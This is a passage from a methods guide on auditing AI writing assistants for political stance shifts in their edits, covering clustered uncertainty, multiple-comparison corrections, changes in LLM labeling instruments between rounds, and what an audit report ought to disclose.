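Trials also cluster by topic. In *Stance Drift*, Liu and colleagues ran 56,000 trials with GPT-5.4. If every trial had been independent, the standard error of the model's preservation rate would have been about 0.2 percentage points. They calculated it from the differences between the 112 propositions and got 0.8 points. The larger figure is the right one for predicting results on similar new propositions.

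Adding more posts on the same topics can't remove the uncertainty that comes from differences between topics. Suppose an audit covers 13 topics and finds an average shift of 6 points toward one party, but the shifts vary between topics with a standard deviation of 10 points. The margin of error for political topics in general is then about ±6 points, however many posts the audit includes on each topic. If the auditor chose the topics because they were controversial or because labeled data existed, that margin is too narrow.

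Testing many topics and assistants will also produce some false alarms. Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated average shifts for nine models on six sets of tweets and eight sets of arguments, 126 estimates in total. Even if no model had shifted anything, we would expect about six of those estimates to look significant at the 5% level. Chance could explain an isolated small shift, but it could hardly explain the imbalance on feminism.

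The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 126 results would need a p-value below 0.0004. A threshold this strict can miss real shifts. It's usually better to name one or two main comparisons in advance, such as the difference between sides averaged over all topics, and treat the others as leads to follow up.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a test more lenient when the aim is to show that an assistant is safe. Liu and colleagues tested whether each model's results were compatible with perfect preservation, and widened their confidence intervals to allow for the 112 propositions, which made it easier for the models to pass. GPT-5.4 still passed on only 2.7% of propositions when the assigned stance was "Agree", compared with 99.1% when it was "Agree strongly". An auditor should claim that an assistant preserves stance only if the whole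 confidence interval lies within the tolerance set in advance. Otherwise, the auditor could clear any assistant by collecting too little data.

### When the assistant or the instrument changes

An audit describes only one version of an assistant. Repeating the same requests on the same original texts shows whether an update changed the edits. But if the developer could have trained the new version on those texts, the auditor also needs fresh ones.

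Updates to the instrument are easier to overlook. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), choosing an LLM to label data means choosing a particular set of errors. In Kotte, the small model Zephyr put the rate of hate speech in a set of tweets at 43.0%, while a small Mistral model put it at 75.2% for the same tweets. An auditor who replaced Zephyr with Mistral between two rounds would have reported a rise of 32 percentage points, even though the data hadn't changed.

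To prevent this, auditors should save every edit and score the same edits with both the old and the new instrument. They should also keep a fixed set of texts with human labels and remeasure the error rates on it after each update. When Pinterest sees an unexpected rise in rule-breaking content, it initially treats the rise as suspect. It repeats the automatic labeling on the same items and has experts check those that contribute most to the rise. If the labels caused the rise, Pinterest remeasures the error rates and corrects the figures for the affected days.

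### What an audit report must disclose

Anyone who can choose among models and prompts after seeing the results can support almost any conclusion. When human labels showed no significant difference, Baumann and colleagues could still get a significant result in 94.4% of cases with at least one of the model and prompt combinations they tested. When there was a real difference, they could get a significant result in the wrong direction in 68.3% of cases. They recommend registering these choices before the analysis and reporting every combination tried.

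An audit of edits should disclose at least the following:

- **Assistant:** the product or API, the model identifier, the dates of testing, the settings, and the full wording of every request and system prompt.
- **Texts:** where they came from, how the auditor chose them, and the number of separate posts and edits per post for each side and topic.
- **Exclusions:** refusals, rejected edits and any flips left out of the analysis, along with results that include them wherever possible.
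- **Instruments:** the targets, versions, prompts and thresholds, including those that the auditor tried and abandoned.
- **Human labels:** who the raters were, what they saw, how many labeled each text, and each text's chance of selection.
- **Errors:** a table comparing automatic with human labels, separately for each side.
- **Results:** raw and corrected rates, confidence intervals that allow for related texts, and every planned comparison, whether or not it was significant.
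- **Interests:** funding and any ties to the companies whose assistants the audit covers.

*Stance Drift* is a good example for much of an audit's reporting. Liu and colleagues list the model identifier, provider and dates for every run, and publish their prompts, code, raw results and human labels. They also disclose that one of them became a visiting researcher at Google, which developed one of the models they tested. Auditors who use private political posts may be unable to publish the texts without exposing the writers. They can still release the scores, labels and selection probabilities under random identifiers. Others could then recalculate the rates, but not check whether the labels were right.
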